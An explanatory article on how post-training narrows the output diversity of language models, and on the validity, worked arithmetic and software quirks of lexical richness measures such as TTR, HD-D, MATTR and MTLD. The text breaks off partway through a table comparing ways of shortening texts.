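# Measuring the Loss of Output Diversity in Tuned Language Models with Corpus Linguistics Tools

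## What it means for a model's answers to lose diversity

Output diversity is the variety in the text that a language model produces. Researchers study it because a chatbot tends to give more uniform answers than the base model it was built from, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, call this effect output diversity collapse and point to reports of it in summarization, reasoning and open-ended writing. Diversity collapse always means a measured fall in variety relative to a stated model, usually the base model.

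ChatGPT's jokes were an early example of uniform answers. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times in early 2023, using ten wordings of the request and a fresh conversation each time. They got 1,008 jokes, and 25 puns accounted for about nine-tenths of them. The top four (a scarecrow, a tomato, a maths book, some atoms) made up about half. The count depended heavily on what they treated as the same joke. Removing exact duplicates left 348 texts, and stripping opening phrases and formatting left 128. The list of 25 appeared only after they merged rewordings of the same pun. They also had no base model to test in the same way, so their count shows that ChatGPT repeated itself but not whether tuning was the cause.

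### How a model writes, and what to count

A language model writes one token at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write the probability that token $y$ comes next as $p_\theta(y \mid x_{<l})$, where $x_{<l}$ is everything before position $l$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Two runs on the same prompt can draw different tokens at any step, after which each continues a different text.

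Two settings control how the model draws each token. Temperature raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so a value below 1 favours the most likely tokens and a value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Top-p keeps just enough of the most likely tokens for their probabilities to add up to $p$, and draws from those.

The spread of probability at each step is different from the variety of the finished texts. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the two and reports that different stages of tuning affect them differently.

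The tokens in this process are subword tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In corpus linguistics, a word token is one occurrence of a word, and a type is one distinct word, however often it occurs. "The cat saw the dog" has five word tokens and four types. The type-token ratio, the simplest measure of lexical richness, is the number of types divided by the number of word tokens, here 0.8. The two kinds of token are easy to confuse. For example, Klypa and Cherednichenko cap answers to creative prompts at 64 subword tokens, so the answers are usually shorter than 64 words.

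### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The models were then trained on another 100 billion tokens of material selected for code, maths and general knowledge, followed by 50 or 100 billion tokens of training on long documents.

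The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on tuning, prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, responds to the same words with two sentences and stops. Some of a base model's variety comes from digressions like these, which few users would miss.

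Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), teaches a model the question-and-answer format. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from example pairs of a prompt and a good response, and only the response tokens count towards the training objective.

Preference optimization then pushes the model towards answers that people, or a model of their judgments, prefer. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) describes how people choose the better of two outputs, a reward model learns from their choices to give each output a single score, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score higher. A penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, keeps the model near its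 instruction-tuned starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Lambert points out a difference that bears on diversity: instruction tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce a particular text token by token, while preference methods judge whole responses and also show the model which kinds to avoid.

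The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced as a final step after the other two. A program checks the answer, rather than a model trained to judge quality. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives the example of a maths problem, where the algorithm receives a reward only if the answer is correct.

The Olmo 3 chat and reasoning models went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, and another variant went straight from the base model to RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues released the intermediate checkpoints, so anyone can measure the same model before and after each stage, which commercial developers rarely allow.

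### Three places to look for variety

Suppose a model answers "tell me a joke" four times:

- My clock quit. It needed more time.
- My cow quit. It wanted greener pay.
- My ghost quit. It saw through me.
- My broom quit. It felt swept aside.

Each answer has seven word tokens and seven types, so within-answer diversity, the variety of words inside a single output, is high. Per-prompt diversity, the variety among several outputs for one prompt, is also high because the four samples contain four different jokes. Across-prompt diversity is the variety among outputs for different prompts. To measure it, we could give the model three more prompts (name my boat, describe rain, write a wedding toast) and keep only the first answer to each of the four. If those answers have nothing in common, across-prompt diversity is high as well.

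Each of these can fall without the others. If the first joke is reworded as "My clock quit. My clock needed time" and the others are changed the same way, every answer drops to five types in seven words, but the model still tells four different jokes. If the model instead tells the original clock joke four times, the words within each answer are as varied as before, and so are the first answers to the four prompts, but a user who asks for another joke gets the same one again. The model could also tell the same four jokes in the same order whatever the prompt. Four samples for any one prompt would still differ, but the first answers to the four prompts would be identical.

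| Change | Types in each seven-word joke | Different jokes in four samples | Different first answers to four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Words repeat inside each joke | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Clock joke every time | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Same four jokes for every prompt | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Real models come close to the third row. Klypa and Cherednichenko print ten answers to "Tell me a funny joke" from a 12-billion-parameter model after ordinary instruction tuning. Four are the same pun about a chicken at a séance, and three are the same pun about atoms.

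Kirk and colleagues give the second and third levels a formal definition that works with any measure $D$ that turns a set of texts into one number. Sample $K$ outputs for each of $N$ prompts and call the set for prompt $i$ $O_i$. Per-prompt diversity is the average score of these sets:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i)$$

Across-prompt diversity takes the first output from each set and scores the collection as a whole:

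$$D\left(\{O_1[1], O_2[1], \ldots, O_N[1]\}\right)$$

Kirk and colleagues, who call the two "per-input" and "across-input", used 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts.

Linguists developed many of their measures to assess individual speakers and writers, such as children learning a language or people with aphasia, so those measures fit the first level most naturally. In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) wanted to measure the third level, so they computed word variety over a whole collection of outputs. A measure that moves through the text in small windows can miss a phrase that is repeated across answers.

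### Form and content

Guo and colleagues, following earlier work by Tevet and Berant, divide diversity into form and content. Form covers vocabulary and syntax, while content, or semantic diversity, is the variety of meanings. "The alarm resigned, wanting extra hours" and "My clock quit. It needed more time" have no words in common but make the same joke. The four invented jokes are about different things, but they share three words out of seven and one sentence pattern. Researchers usually estimate semantic diversity with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

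Variety of wording and semantic diversity can move in opposite directions under tuning. Karouzos and colleagues compared the Olmo 3 base model with the fully tuned reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, on story-writing prompts. From the base model to the tuned one, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

A diversity score is meaningful only for text that meets a basic standard of quality. Guo and colleagues point out that an untrained model with random parameters can produce strings with high lexical diversity but no practical value.

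### What depends on it

Diversity matters most obviously in creative work. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sorted about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, and found that about 58% asked for creative content and 15% for brainstorming. Jiang and colleagues worry that human thinking may also grow more uniform if millions of people bring such requests to models with a narrow range of ideas. Measurements of model output can support the claim that the models' range is narrow, but not the prediction about how people's thinking will change.

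On contested questions, the concern is that one point of view crowds out the rest. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 Think had lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity on PRISM, a collection of prompts on which people's values differ. They caution that such a score can show that answers have become more alike, but not which perspectives have disappeared. Social scientists who hope to replace human respondents with simulated ones face a similar problem. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* notes that simulated populations are useful only if they capture the range of concepts found among different people.

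Losing diversity also reduces the accuracy gained by sampling many answers and picking one. Majority voting, for example, picks the most frequent of, say, 16 answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that voting raised accuracy on grade-school maths problems by 24 points for the base model and 0.4 points for Olmo 3 Think. Most of that difference is unsurprising, since Olmo 3 Think already solved 93% on the first attempt and the base model 56%. A comparison of two other results, on algebra problems, is more informative because both models solved about 49% on the first attempt. The model with twice the variety among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, while the other gained 7. The two also differed in training, so this is suggestive rather than conclusive. Some loss of variety is welcome, as when a model stops giving wrong answers to an arithmetic question.

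Finally, developers train new models on the output of old ones, so uniform output becomes uniform training data. Guo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which repeated training on synthetic text lowered lexical, syntactic and semantic diversity.

That last process is called model collapse, and it is easy to confuse with diversity collapse. In model collapse, successive models that learn from generated text get worse, and rare material disappears first. Diversity collapse could result from a single round of tuning on text written by people. A third term, mode collapse, describes a model that concentrates its probability on one or a few kinds of answer when others are as good. Even specialists confuse these terms, as when EleutherAI, a research group, lists the paper on mode collapse mentioned above as *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*.

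### A dispute over the instruments

Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A two-dimensional plot of the answers' embeddings showed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Across 100 open-ended prompts, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2.

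Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are too easy a standard, since answers to unrelated prompts share neither topic nor format. They instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of them, which is certainly concentrated, but the rest fell into small groups with no prominent second cluster. The number of groups also depended on the clustering method. Over the twelve topics they tested, one method produced between 22 and 41 groups per topic, and another produced between 6 and 17 from the same answers.

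Both papers examine how similar the answers are, but not whether tuning made them similar. Their disagreement is still relevant to whether tuning narrows a model's output. Answering that question also requires knowing which tools can detect the narrowing. The first difficulty for tools that count words is that tuned and untuned models write answers of different lengths.

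## How to compute word richness when texts differ in length

A 400-word answer nearly always has a lower type-token ratio (TTR) than a 50-word answer from the same model on the same subject. It may contain four times as many distinct words, but it has eight times as many words in total. Differences in raw TTR therefore partly reflect differences in length. Linguists first tried to cancel this effect with a formula, and later turned to cutting every text to the same length before counting.

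### Why the type-token ratio falls

The first few words of a text are usually all different, but repeats become more likely as the list of words already used grows.

This happens because word frequencies are very uneven, as Zipf's law describes. In a large text, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to $1/r$, where $r$ is its rank from most to least frequent. The second word occurs about half as often as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. A few common words, such as "the" and "of", make up much of any text, and all of them soon appear. After that, new types can come only from the many rare words, each of which is very unlikely to be the next word.

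Heaps' law describes the resulting growth. If $N$ is the number of word tokens and $V$ the number of types, then roughly

$$V = kN^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1.$$

With $\beta = 0.7$, doubling the length of a text multiplies its number of types by about 1.62 and its TTR by about 0.81. The computer scientist Lavrenko modelled this vocabulary growth as repeated sampling of words from a fixed distribution, and found a distribution that fits real word frequencies better than Zipf's formula.

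In *Length Dependence of Vocabulary Richness*, Zechner (2023) measured how the number of types grows with text length in Swedish newspapers, blogs, novels and other collections. He cut each collection into chunks of equal length and averaged the number of types per chunk, using lengths from 10 words up to 500 million words for the largest collections. TTR fell as the chunks grew. On a log-log plot of type count against chunk length, the points lay close to a straight line, as Heaps' law predicts.

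### Formulas that try to cancel length

Three classic measures transform $V$ and $N$ into a number meant to stay the same as a text grows. Each would stay the same if vocabulary grew along one particular curve.

| Measure | Formula | Growth curve that would keep it constant |
|---|---|---|
| Guiraud's $R$ | $V/\sqrt{N}$ | $V = R\sqrt{N}$ |
| Herdan's $C$ | $\log V / \log N$ | $V = N^{C}$ |
| Maas's $a$ | $a^2 = (\log N - \log V)/(\log N)^2$ | $\log V = \log N - a^2(\log N)^2$ |

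Guiraud's $R$ corrects for length only if vocabulary grows with the square root of length. If vocabulary grows faster, as with $\beta = 0.7$, $R$ rises by about 15% each time the text doubles. *Les mystères des vocables* (Évrard, 1994) reviews a book on these measures by the linguist André Cossette, who found that $R$ rises up to a certain length and then falls. He also found that the turning point depends on how rich the text is, so no single correction can work for all texts.

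Herdan took $C$ from a law of relative growth in biology. On a plot of $\log V$ against $\log N$, it corresponds to a straight line through the origin. Zechner found that the best-fitting line for some of his collections met the vertical axis at 0.4 instead. In that case

$$C = \beta + \frac{0.4}{\log N},$$

which shrinks as the text grows. With a slope of 0.7 and logarithms to base 10, $C$ would be 0.90 for a text of 100 words and 0.80 for one of 10,000, with no change in the underlying growth. Yet the true curve must start at the origin, because a text of one word has exactly one type. So the line has to bend somewhere.

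Maas's formula models the curve as a parabola on the same plot, so $\log V$ falls further and further behind $\log N$. A higher $a$ means a poorer vocabulary, the reverse of $R$ and $C$. Zechner found that it separated his collections slightly better than Herdan's formula did. But a parabola with one adjustable number cannot fit vocabulary growth in every text, and in tests all three measures still vary with length.

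### Sampling every text down to the same size

The alternative is to compare texts at equal length, as *Vocabulary Richness* (Labbé and Hubert, 1994) did for sixteen press conferences by Charles de Gaulle. The shortest, in September 1961, had 5,299 words and 1,423 types, a TTR of 0.27. The longest, in September 1965, had 7,958 words and 2,023 types, a TTR of 0.25. The 1961 conference looks richer by raw TTR, but the 1965 conference would have about 1,583 types if reduced to 5,299 words, 160 more than the 1961 conference.

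We can compute how many types a random sample of $n$ tokens from the longer text would contain on average. This is better than cutting off the end of the text, which is cruder and gives a result that depends on which part remains. The sampling works like writing each token on a slip of paper and drawing $n$ slips from an urn without putting any back. If the text has $N$ tokens, there are $\binom{N}{n}$ possible samples, which is the number of ways to choose $n$ things out of $N$.

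Now take a word that occurs $f$ times. A sample without that word must come entirely from the other $N - f$ slips, so there are $\binom{N-f}{n}$ such samples. The probability that the word appears at least once is therefore

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-f}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

Adding up these probabilities over all types gives the expected number of types in the sample. Dividing by $n$ turns it into an expected type-token ratio, which is HD-D:

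$$\text{HD-D} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{N-f_i}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}\right].$$

HD-D is named after the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. When $n$ equals $N$, the sample is the whole text and HD-D equals TTR.

Take a text of ten words with six types, which occur 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. Its TTR is 0.60. For samples of five there are $\binom{10}{5} = 252$ possibilities:

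- The word with four occurrences is absent from $\binom{6}{5} = 6$ samples, so it appears with probability $1 - 6/252 = 0.976$.
- The word with two occurrences is absent from $\binom{8}{5} = 56$ samples, so it appears with probability 0.778.
- Each of the four single words is absent from $\binom{9}{5} = 126$ samples, so it appears with probability 0.5.

The total is $0.976 + 0.778 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3.754$ expected types, and dividing by five gives an HD-D of 0.75.

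If we repeat the text once, every frequency doubles. There are still six types but now twenty words, so TTR halves to 0.30. HD-D at $n = 5$ falls only to 0.69. It falls because a word that occurred once in the original text could not appear twice in a sample, and now it can. As we add more copies, TTR approaches zero, but HD-D stays above 0.64.

Copying a text adds repetition as well as length, so some fall is reasonable. HD-D is unaffected by length in the sense that a random part of a text has, on average, exactly the same HD-D as the whole, provided that the part has at least $n$ words. This is because if we choose 200 words at random from a 400-word answer, and then 42 at random from those 200, the result is a random 42 words from the original 400. A real short answer is not a random part of a long one, though, and may differ in vocabulary for other reasons.

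### Simpson's index and Yule's K

At $n = 2$ the method reduces to a question about pairs: how often do two randomly drawn words match? The ecologist's version of this is Simpson's concentration index, which Simpson proposed in 1949 for counting species. For words drawn without replacement it is

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{V}\frac{f_i(f_i-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

In the ten-word text, the word that occurs four times contributes $4 \times 3 = 12$ to the numerator, the word that occurs twice contributes 2, and the words that occur once contribute nothing. So $\lambda = 14/90$, or about 0.16. In *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, Bestgen equates HD-D at $n = 2$ with $1 - \lambda$, the probability that two randomly drawn words differ. Strictly, HD-D is $1 - \lambda/2$, since a pair of identical words still contains one type. The two formulas rank texts in the same order.

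Yule's $K$, from 1944, comes from the same question when the first slip goes back into the urn before the second draw. A word with frequency $f$ then comes up both times with probability $(f/N)^2$. Some of these matches are the very same slip drawn twice, which happens with probability $1/N$. Yule's formula subtracts them and multiplies the rest by 10,000 for convenience:

$$K = 10{,}000\left(\sum_{i=1}^{V}\frac{f_i^2}{N^2} - \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

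For the ten-word text, $K = 10{,}000 \times (0.24 - 0.10) = 1{,}400$. Dividing $K$ by 10,000 gives $\lambda(N-1)/N$, so the two indices are practically equivalent for texts of a few hundred words. Both rise with repetition, so a higher value means a less varied text.

| Measure | Ten-word text | Same text printed twice |
|---|---|---|
| TTR | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Guiraud's $R$ | 1.90 | 1.34 |
| Herdan's $C$ | 0.78 | 0.60 |
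| HD-D, $n = 5$ | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Simpson's $\lambda$ (higher means more repetition) | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Yule's $K$ (higher means more repetition) | 1,400 | 1,900 |

Common words dominate both $\lambda$ and $K$. In the ten-word text, one word contributes 12 of the 14 in Simpson's numerator. Évrard reports that Cossette concluded $K$ is fairly insensitive to length but only incidentally connected with vocabulary richness. A text could gain dozens of rare words with little effect on $K$.

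### From Muller to McCarthy and Jarvis

The idea behind HD-D is much older than its name. In 1964 the French linguist Charles Muller published a way to calculate how many types a text would have at a shorter length, and Évrard independently published the same idea in the same year. If $V_f$ is the number of types that occur $f$ times, Muller's formula for a reduced length $n$ is

$$V'(n) = V - \sum_f V_f\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^f.$$

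The formula treats each occurrence of a word as if it had an independent chance $n/N$ of staying in the text. A type disappears only if all its occurrences do. When we halve the ten-word text, each word that occurs once disappears with probability 1/2, the word that occurs twice with probability 1/4, and the one that occurs four times with probability 1/16. That leaves $6 - 2 - 0.25 - 0.0625 = 3.69$ expected types, compared with 3.75 from the exact calculation.

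Muller's version uses the binomial distribution, which is only an approximation because draws without replacement are not independent. Évrard notes that Muller and Cossette both recognised the hypergeometric distribution as the better model. In 1994, Cossette judged that the hypergeometric took far too much computer time to be worthwhile when the binomial gave such similar results.

Labbé and Hubert also pointed out that words about a particular subject cluster where a speaker discusses it, so a continuous excerpt usually has fewer types than a random selection of the same size. They divided the vocabulary into general words, which follow Muller's formula, and specialised words, whose number grows in proportion to text length. For de Gaulle's conference of January 1964, they put the specialised share at 23%, which lowered the estimated number of types at 5,299 words from 1,548 to 1,504.

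Researchers on language learning came to the exact version by another route. Malvern and colleagues had promoted a program called vocd, which draws many random samples of between 35 and 50 words from a text and averages the TTR at each size. The program then looks for the value of $D$ that makes the curve

$$\text{TTR}(n) = \frac{D}{n}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2n}{D}} - 1\right)$$

fit those averages best. The resulting score, usually written vocd-D, is higher for richer texts. In 2007 McCarthy and Jarvis showed that vocd was approximating by random draws what the hypergeometric distribution gives exactly. They proposed HD-D with $n = 42$, close to the middle of vocd's range. Bestgen reports that correlations between the two scores are usually well above 0.90. Since vocd draws at random, it can also give slightly different scores on repeated runs, whereas HD-D always gives the same one.

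### The choice of sample size

HD-D removes the effect of text length, but the user must choose $n$, and that choice can determine which text scores as richer. Two more ten-word texts illustrate this. In text A, one word occurs five times and five others occur once each. In text B, five words occur twice each.

| | Text A: 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Text B: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| HD-D, $n = 2$ | 0.89 | 0.94 |
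| HD-D, $n = 5$ | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| HD-D, $n = 8$ | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| TTR ($n = 10$) | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Text B has higher word richness than Text A in small samples because no single word dominates it. The order reverses in large samples because Text A has more types in total, and a large sample includes most of them.

The same thing happens at realistic lengths. In a 300-word text, a 50-word sample has a 17% chance of containing a given word that occurs once, and about a 98% chance of containing a word that occurs twenty times. A larger sample can hardly increase the common word's contribution, but the rare word's contribution keeps growing in proportion to $n$. Ecologists described this effect in the 1970s. It also explains McCarthy and Jarvis's odd finding that adding a second copy of a word that occurs only once can raise HD-D. The second copy nearly doubles the word's chance of appearing in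 a sample.

Bestgen suggests computing HD-D at several sample sizes $n$ and checking that the conclusion holds at each. If rare words matter as much as common ones, he would set $n$ to the length of the shortest text. If comparison with earlier studies matters more, he would set $n$ to 42.

Another option is to describe richness with a curve instead of a single number. Zechner plotted richness at many text lengths and found that the curves for different genres had different shapes and that some crossed. Évrard had earlier proposed tracking the entropy of a text's word frequencies as the text grows and fitting a parabola to it. One coefficient measures the writer's tendency to diversify, and another measures how soon that tendency weakens.

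### Measures that move through the text

All the measures so far ignore word order. Local measures instead work on runs of consecutive words. The following passage of 20 words and 11 types, with a TTR of 0.55, is enough to show how the three main ones work:

> The cat saw the dog and the dog saw the cat. Then a bird sang and the cat ran home.

**Mean segmental type-token ratio (MSTTR).** Cut the text into segments of equal length, compute TTR in each and take the average. Studies of language learners usually use segments of 50 words, but five will do here:

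| Segment | Types | TTR |
|---|---|---|
| the cat saw the dog | 4 | 0.8 |
| and the dog saw the | 4 | 0.8 |
| cat then a bird sang | 5 | 1.0 |
| and the cat ran home | 5 | 1.0 |

The average is 0.90. MSTTR drops any words left over after the last full segment, which can be a serious loss for short answers. In a 99-word answer with segments of 50, the last 49 words would have no effect on the score.

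**Moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR).** Instead of cutting the text, slide a window along it one word at a time. With a window of five words, the first position covers words 1 to 5, the second words 2 to 6, and so on up to words 16 to 20. That makes 16 windows. Their type counts are 4, 5, 4, 3, 4, 4 and 4, followed by nine windows with five types each. In general, if $V_i$ is the number of types in window $i$,

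$$\text{MATTR} = \frac{1}{n(N-n+1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N-n+1} V_i.$$

Here the sum is 73, so MATTR is $73/80$, or 0.91. The lowest count comes from the fourth window, "the dog and the dog", which MSTTR split between two segments. MATTR leaves out no words, and its result does not depend on where segment boundaries fall.

Covington and McFall developed the moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) in a project on psychological research into speech. *MATTR User Manual* (Covington, 2007) recommends a window of 100 words or fewer to detect repetition, and a larger one, up to the length of the shortest text, to gauge the size of a writer's vocabulary. Plotting the ratio for each window also shows where in a long text the vocabulary becomes more or less varied.

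The **measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD)** is based on how long a run of words can be before its TTR drops below a fixed threshold. The usual threshold, from McCarthy and Jarvis, is 0.72. MATTR instead measures the TTR of runs of a fixed length.

We recompute the ratio after every word, starting at the beginning of the passage. It is 1.0 for "the cat saw", drops to 0.75 at the second "the", rises to 0.83 at "and", and drops to $5/7 = 0.71$ at the third "the". This is below 0.72, so the first segment ends after seven words and the count restarts at the next word, "dog".

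The remaining 13 words contain 11 types, a ratio of 0.85, so the text ends before the second segment is complete. MTLD counts this leftover as a fraction of a segment, according to how far its ratio has fallen from 1 towards the threshold:

$$\frac{1 - 0.846}{1 - 0.72} = 0.55.$$

The forward pass therefore has 1.55 segments, and $20/1.55$ gives 12.9 words per segment.

The procedure then runs again from the last word to the first. This time the ratio first falls below 0.72 at the sixteenth word. The remaining four words, "the saw cat the" in reverse order, have a ratio of 0.75 and count as 0.89 of a segment.

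| Pass | Complete segment | Leftover | TTR of leftover | Segments in all | Words per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 7 words | 13 words | 0.85 | 1.55 | 12.9 |
| Backward | 16 words | 4 words | 0.75 | 1.89 | 10.6 |

MTLD is the average of the two passes, 11.7 words. The passes give different values because their segments end in different places, and averaging them reduces the effect of an arbitrary starting point. The leftover partial segment is still a weakness, particularly for varied texts, which have few complete segments to average it with.

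Some versions of MTLD, including the one Bestgen describes, do not allow a segment to end before its tenth word. Under that rule, the first segment above would have had ten words instead of seven. Without it, two or three repeated words near the start of a segment can end it almost at once.

### Repetition beyond the window

The word "cat" appears three times in the passage, at positions 2, 11 and 18. No five-word window contains two of these occurrences, so MATTR counts the word as new each time. HD-D with the same sample size, $n = 5$, is 0.85, compared with 0.91 for MATTR, because a random sample can combine words from anywhere in the passage. Shuffling the words would leave HD-D unchanged but would generally change scores computed from consecutive words, such as MATTR.

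A more extreme case is a text of 100 different words followed by an exact copy of itself. Any 50 consecutive words are all different, so MATTR with a window of 50 is 1.00 with or without the copy. Adding the copy lowers HD-D with $n = 42$ from 1.00 to 0.90. MTLD also reflects some of the repetition because its segments vary in length, and the first one ends at the 139th word, 39 words into the copy.

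Bestgen's own example is an essay whose conclusion repeats much of its introduction. Chatbot answers often have this structure.

Local measures can still be valid, since a reader may well notice a word repeated within a sentence and overlook the same word three pages later. According to Bestgen's *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)* (2025), the choice depends on whether one's definition of lexical diversity should count distant repetitions. Bestgen considers this partly a question for cognitive psychologists, because it concerns how long the words people have read affect their processing of later ones. A limited span is easy to defend for a 50,000-word novel but needs a justification for an answer of a few hundred words.

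### Uneven weights in MATTR

Bestgen also criticizes MATTR for counting words near the ends of a text in fewer windows than words in the middle. The first word is in only one window, the second in two, and so on until the count reaches the window size. Near the end of the text, the count falls back to one in the same way. With a window of 50, only the two middle words of a 100-word answer are in the full 50 windows, compared with 902 words of a 1,000-word answer.

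To isolate the effect, Bestgen built an artificial text of five words, one of which, *a*, occurs once and the other, *r*, four times. The window covers three words:

| Text | Types in each window | MATTR |
|---|---|---|
| a r r r r | 2, 1, 1 | 0.44 |
| r a r r r | 2, 2, 1 | 0.56 |
| r r a r r | 2, 2, 2 | 0.67 |
| r r r a r | 1, 2, 2 | 0.56 |
| r r r r a | 1, 1, 2 | 0.44 |

Moving one rare word from the edge to the middle raises MATTR from 0.44 to 0.67. In every row, TTR is 0.40 and HD-D with $n = 3$ is 0.53. The difference in MATTR comes only from the number of windows that include *a*. It cannot come from repetitions being closer together or further apart, since every window contains at least two copies of *r* wherever *a* stands.

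Bestgen then repeated the exercise at a more realistic size, with a text of 200 words, a window of 50 and 48 words that occur once. MATTR was 0.176 with those 48 words together at one end, 0.338 with them together in the middle, and 0.10 with half at each end.

No real text consists of one word repeated 152 times, so these figures show the possible size of the effect rather than its usual size. The weighting would do little harm if words that occur only once were spread evenly through a text. To check this, Bestgen compared the share of such words in the first and last 49 words of 180 texts by learners of Italian with their share in between. Some texts had noticeably more at the ends and others had more in the middle. The published version reports the same for learners of Czech, German and English. Language models may distribute these words differently from learners, for instance if they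 open and close their answers with stock phrases. A difference in where two models place these words could then look like a difference in richness.

Joining the end of the text to its beginning would give every word equal weight, but some windows would then combine words from opposite ends of the text. These windows would make up a larger share of all windows in a short text than in a long one. Bestgen recommends MATTR for tracking how richness changes through a long text, and HD-D for scoring a whole text unless the researcher wants a local view.

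### Settings and software

Two programs can give different scores for the same text. Bestgen compared TAALED, a free program for measuring lexical diversity, with koRpus, a package for the R programming language, and with his own code. As a test he used the opening of *Alice in Wonderland*, up to the hundredth type, which arrives at word 165. Programs often disagree about where one word ends and another begins, as in "daisy-chain", so he first replaced each type with an ordinary noun that all three would handle alike. They then agreed on everything except Maas's measure:

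| Measure | Score for the *Alice* passage |
|---|---|
| TTR | 0.606 |
| Guiraud's $R$ | 7.785 |
| Herdan's $C$ | 0.902 |
| HD-D, $n = 42$ | 0.828 |
| MATTR, window of 50 | 0.799 |
| MSTTR, segments of 50 | 0.813 |
| MTLD, threshold 0.72 | 77.8 words |
| Maas's measure | 0.044 or 0.139 |

For Maas's measure, TAALED reports $a^2$ with base-10 logarithms, while the other two report a value that matches $a$ with natural logarithms. Both are legitimate, but comparing one with the other would be meaningless.

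koRpus' *MATTR* function defaults to a window of 100 words, while studies of language learners usually use 50. A larger window contains more repetition and gives a lower score. Researchers also have to decide whether "is", "was" and "be" are three types, as Bestgen counts them, or one.

Very short answers are a problem for all the usual settings. A seven-word joke is too short for HD-D at $n = 42$ or for a window of 50. If its seven words are all different, MTLD is also undefined, because the type-token ratio never falls and there are no segments to divide by.

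## Which richness measures pass tests of validity

A richness measure that is unaffected by text length should give the same score to a text and a shorter, equally rich version of it. Testing this requires researchers to shorten texts without changing their richness, and several disputes about which measures work stem from differences in how researchers did this.

In 1998 Tweedie and Baayen tested a range of measures that linguists had proposed as constants, numbers that stay the same as a text grows. All of them varied substantially and systematically with text length, although three should in theory have been constant or nearly so. Simpson's $\lambda$, for instance, has the same average in random samples of any size. The theory assumes that words occur at random, but in real prose they cluster by subject.

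### Four ways to shorten a text

The most common test is parallel sampling. As Bestgen describes it, researchers cut every text to, say, 300 words, score the whole, and compare the result with the average score of its two halves, its three thirds and its four quarters. Every size includes the same words, but Bestgen objects that splitting the text changes which words occur together.

Two four-word texts illustrate what this does to a global measure, here HD-D with $n = 2$:

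| Text | Average HD-D of the two halves | HD-D of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| cat cat dog dog | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| cat dog cat dog | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Under parallel sampling, HD-D appears to rise with length in the first text and fall with length in the second. Yet both whole texts score 0.83, and random pairs of words from either text also average 0.83. The halves score differently only because each word appears in just one half of the first text, while both words appear in each half of the second.

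Local measures have a milder form of the problem. MATTR with a window of 50 words averages over 191 windows in a 240-word text. Cutting the text into quarters leaves only 11 windows in each, or 44 in all, because the other 147 cross a cut.

The alternatives take words from all over the text. Random sampling shuffles the text and keeps the first $m$ words, then repeats this thousands of times and averages the scores. Ordered random sampling picks words the same way but puts them back in their original order, so the sample resembles a text with words blanked out. Bestgen adapted alternating-token sampling from an older split-half method. It divides the text into blocks of two, three or four words and assigns one randomly chosen word from each block to each sample.

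If we number the words of a 12-word text, each method might produce a half like this:

| Method | Words in the half |
|---|---|
| Parallel | 1 2 3 4 5 6 |
| Random | 9 2 12 5 1 10 |
| Ordered random | 1 2 5 9 10 12 |
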